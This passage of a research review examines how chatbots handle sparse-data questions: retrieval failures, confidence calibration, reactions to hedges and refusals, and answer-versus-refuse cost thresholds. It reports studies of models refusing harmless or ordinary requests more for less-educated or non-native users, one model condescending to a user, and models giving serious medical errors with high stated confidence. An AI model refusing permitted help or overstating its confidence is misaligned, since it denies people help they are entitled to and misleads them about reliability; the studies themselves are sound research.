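Wrong-jurisdiction errors are a particular danger for small places. Most search programs match the wording of the question, so a search for a Queensland tenancy rule may return the New South Wales rule if the two read almost alike. Magesh and colleagues warn that even when the search finds a special local rule, the model may follow the general rule that appeared more often in its training data.

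### When the search finds nothing relevant

A search program ranks the documents it has, so it returns a top result even when none of them is relevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. For a question about a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on bankruptcy and patent cases. To abstain in the right place, the model would have to detect that the retrieved passages do not answer the question. Demir's test with court holdings suggests that most models are bad at this.

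The system could instead decline when the search score is low. But in Jiang and colleagues' test with hidden abstracts, that score only moderately predicted whether anything relevant remained. A threshold strict enough to block most irrelevant results would therefore also block many useful ones.

Search can help with sparse subjects when documents about them exist, as it did with state unemployment law and ultra-rare diseases. For the diseases, it depended on profiles that experts had already written.

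OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that some questions will remain unanswerable regardless of the model's size or search ability. Better search won't help with questions about a disease with two published case reports, or a bylaw that a town has never put online, so the system still has to decline to answer.

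## What do people do with a stated confidence or a refusal?

In experiments, a model's own confidence predicted whether its answers were correct much better than people's judgments did. People also dislike refusals, and how much a refusal harms them depends on what other sources of help they have.

### What models know and what people think they know

Most chatbots show users only text, so users have to guess from the writing how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's token-probability confidence. The researchers chose questions from across the range of that confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63%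 of them right. The test is therefore more like use where training data are sparse than like ordinary use.

The table shows how well the models and the 122 people who read ordinary explanations told right answers from wrong ones.

| AUROC | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's judgement | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

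People were only slightly better than chance at judging the models' answers, and on the exam questions they overestimated how often the models were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers on it.

The other 179 participants read explanations of varying length that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They understood the wording and trusted the unsure answers least. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. All three models are now obsolete, but the effect of length probably depends more on readers than on the model.

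Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. But the wording can only be as informative as the model's confidence score, so it would help little in a language such as Yoruba.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers but did not make their own more accurate, because people who recognised a doubtful answer did not know a better one. Participants answered the exam questions after seeing the model's answers, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A tenant who reads "I am not sure" about a notice period likewise has no better answer unless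 they can look up the law or ask someone.

### When the stated number is almost always high

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about real radiology reports, each asked with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance. The models rated their confidence in each of the 12,000 answers from 1 to 10. Another model graded the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

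| | GPT-4o mini | Grok 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 113 | 7 | 26 |
| Serious errors with confidence of 8 or more | 106 (94%) | 7 (100%) | 16 (62%) |

Across the three models, 88.4% of the serious errors came with a confidence of at least 8. (The abstract counts 131 serious errors, but the figures for the individual models add up to 146, and the percentage is based on the 146.) In one case, a model gave false reassurance about a new blood clot.

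The 88.4% partly reflects how rarely the models gave a low number. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69% a 10. Claude's ratings were more useful than the headline figure suggests. The published rates imply that it rated about 97% of all its answers at least 8, but only 62% of its serious errors. Withholding the 3% rated below 8 would have stopped 10 of its 26 serious errors. However, a patient who saw a single answer rated 9 could not know that 9 was the model's usual rating. The study involved no patients, so it does not show how they would have reacted.

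### Words of certainty in five languages

Words such as "I think" and "definitely" can express confidence without a number, but their force differs between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to use such words when answering exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. For each language pair, 45 bilingual people then saw difficult geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, along with the opening words of an answer. They chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up themselves.

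| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| People relied on such wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Wrong and relied on (product of the two) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is a rough estimate because it combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. There, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak ones such as "I think". This extra caution protected people less than one would expect, because the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Speakers who hedge out of politeness may not take a hedge as a warning, so a developer who translates an English warning word for word could weaken it.

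In Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, the highest share of the five languages. The models produced too few weakly worded answers in Mandarin, so the researchers did not test how much people rely on answers in that language.

Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that all five languages are high-resource, and their participants were fluent in English. How a Swahili or Yoruba speaker would interpret a chatbot's hedges is still unknown. Chatbots also rarely hedge unless the prompt requests it, and people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on factual questions with the detail that identified the subject removed. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed, in wording that gave users no warning.

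### Doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases

Doctors can check a model's answer against their own knowledge. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether that knowledge protects them. At a large hospital in Chengdu, China, 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients from admission records. Seven had just finished their residency, seven were senior doctors in other fields, and 14 were haematologists at two levels of seniority. They diagnosed each patient first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning.

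The suggestions helped the recent residents and the doctors from other fields, who had initially scored well below the haematologists. After seeing the list, their scores no longer differed significantly from the haematologists', although groups of seven are too small to show that they had caught up. The haematologists did not improve significantly. Reading the reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone, which fits the finding that longer explanations do not help people judge an answer.

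When the right disease was missing from the list, the odds that a doctor's diagnosis failed to improve were about 46 times as high, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 6 to nearly 5,900). Showing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that these lists, which they call biased, often mislead doctors. But their measure groups diagnoses that stayed the same with those that got worse. A list without the right disease is unlikely to improve a diagnosis, so the effect would be large even if the lists misled nobody.

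The doctors gave these lists low ratings, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that anyone noticed the problem in time. In a separate test on 158 patients, the models tended to do better on patients whose admitting doctors had done well. A doctor struggling with a case is therefore more likely than usual to get a list without the right disease. Yu and colleagues recommend withholding suggestions when the model's confidence is low, but they did not show the doctors a confidence score, so they did not test whether one would have helped.

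### How people respond to refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared right answers, wrong answers and refusals in a single experiment. Each of 599 Americans rated replies to 18 general questions. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group, and in some groups the refusals gave a short reason, such as "I found conflicting information".

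Participants rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so they partly recognised the errors. They were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were.

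This matters most to people who get many refusals. The refusal rate in the experiment was 22% (4 of 18), while the 0.9 threshold in the voice-assistant study withheld 64% of Swahili requests on one interface. A short explanation may therefore do little for those users. Telling people where else to ask might have helped more, but the explanations in the experiment didn't do that.

Participants did not rate answers from a system that sometimes declined as more accurate or more confident than answers from a system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues warn that if developers train models on such ratings, the models may learn to guess. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone facing eviction might feel differently about a wrong answer.

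### Do refusals fall evenly on users?

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three 2024 models by putting a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. One of the models refused some users much more often than others.

| Share of questions refused | No biography | Less educated, non-native English speaker |
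|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how three models answered users with different invented biographies. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for less educated users and non-native speakers. On science questions, the drop was clear mainly for Claude. Claude also refused to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as anatomy and women's health. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects.

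Later tests do not show a consistent penalty, though they measure different things. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) asked models open medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 8 of 400 questions in Zulu, 6 in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the three. Poor answers were much more common than refusals. Across ten models, an automated grader scored 10% of answers in English below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash still scored well in the lower-resource languages.

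Stating an identity can have the opposite effect on refusals from revealing it through dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the replies were more negative about sensitive subjects. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit words for identity.

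Whether a model refuses may depend more on the task than on the user. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that prompts with a persona led models to refuse harmless requests 14.7% of the time when the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, but 1.4% of the time when it was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 87% across models.

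In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm an immigrant" to messages from people in distress. When the messages were about suicide, six models refused at similar rates for majority and marginalised identities. But several models more often blamed the distress on hardship related to a marginalised identity, even though the writer had not made that connection. A model can therefore refuse both groups at similar rates and still give marginalised users worse answers.

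Many of these refusals come from rules about sensitive subjects rather than from low confidence, and a user may not be able to tell which is the reason. A woman who gets no answer about her health might conclude that the answer is unknown. It is hard to find a repeat of the 2024 test on today's leading models with less educated and non-native speakers.

### When a refused user has nowhere else to go

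People with no lawyer, interpreter or specialist may be better off with a flawed answer than with none. Refusal also withholds many right answers that they cannot get elsewhere. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard over half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

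A confident error can be worse than no answer. A tenant wrongly told that an eviction notice is invalid may stay, miss the chance to negotiate and lose the tenancy in court. A patient falsely reassured about a blood clot may put off treatment they would otherwise have sought. People without an adviser are the least likely to have someone catch the mistake.

A calculation shows that both arguments can be right. Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot whether a notice is valid, and acting on a wrong belief would cost either of them $6,000. The first can call an advice service, which takes $150 worth of time and is right 98% of the time. The second speaks little English, cannot reach an adviser before the deadline and would otherwise guess, with a 40% chance of being right. The chatbot's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and each tenant would act on it.

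| Expected cost | First tenant | Second tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.30 × $6,000 = $1,800 | 0.30 × $6,000 = $1,800 |
| Chatbot refuses | $150 + 0.02 × $6,000 = $270 | 0.60 × $6,000 = $3,600 |
| Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | 95.5% | 40% |

A shared threshold of 80% would refuse both of them. That saves the first tenant $1,530 on average and costs the second $1,800.

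More generally, let $L$ be the cost of acting on a wrong belief, $q$ the chance that the user's alternative gives the right answer, and $h$ the cost of using that alternative. If the chatbot's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is better when $(1-p)L < h + (1-q)L$, which simplifies to

$$p > q - \frac{h}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule with the penalty for a refusal based on what the user would do next. If that alternative takes no money or effort, the confidence threshold for answering equals the alternative's accuracy.

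Suppose the second tenant would be cautious about their own guess but would stop looking for help after a confident answer, so that a wrong answer from the chatbot costs $9,000 instead of $6,000. Refusing still costs $3,600, so the threshold for answering rises from 40% to 60%. An honest statement of doubt could lower it again if it made the tenant more cautious.

The calculation also depends on the true chance that the answer is right. If the chatbot reports 70% confidence but is right only 30% of the time on questions like this one, answering costs the second tenant $4,200 on average, and refusing is better. The people who would gain most from a lower threshold often ask about subjects or in languages where a model's confidence is least reliable.

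A lower threshold for people without advisers is also uncomfortable as a policy because it deliberately gives them a larger share of wrong answers. To apply it, the system would have to know each user's alternatives, which it could ask about. The system could also improve those alternatives. If the refusal connected the second tenant to a free service with an interpreter, and using it cost $300 in lost work, the tenant's threshold would rise from 40% to 93%. Refusing a 70% answer would then cost $420 on average instead of $3,600.
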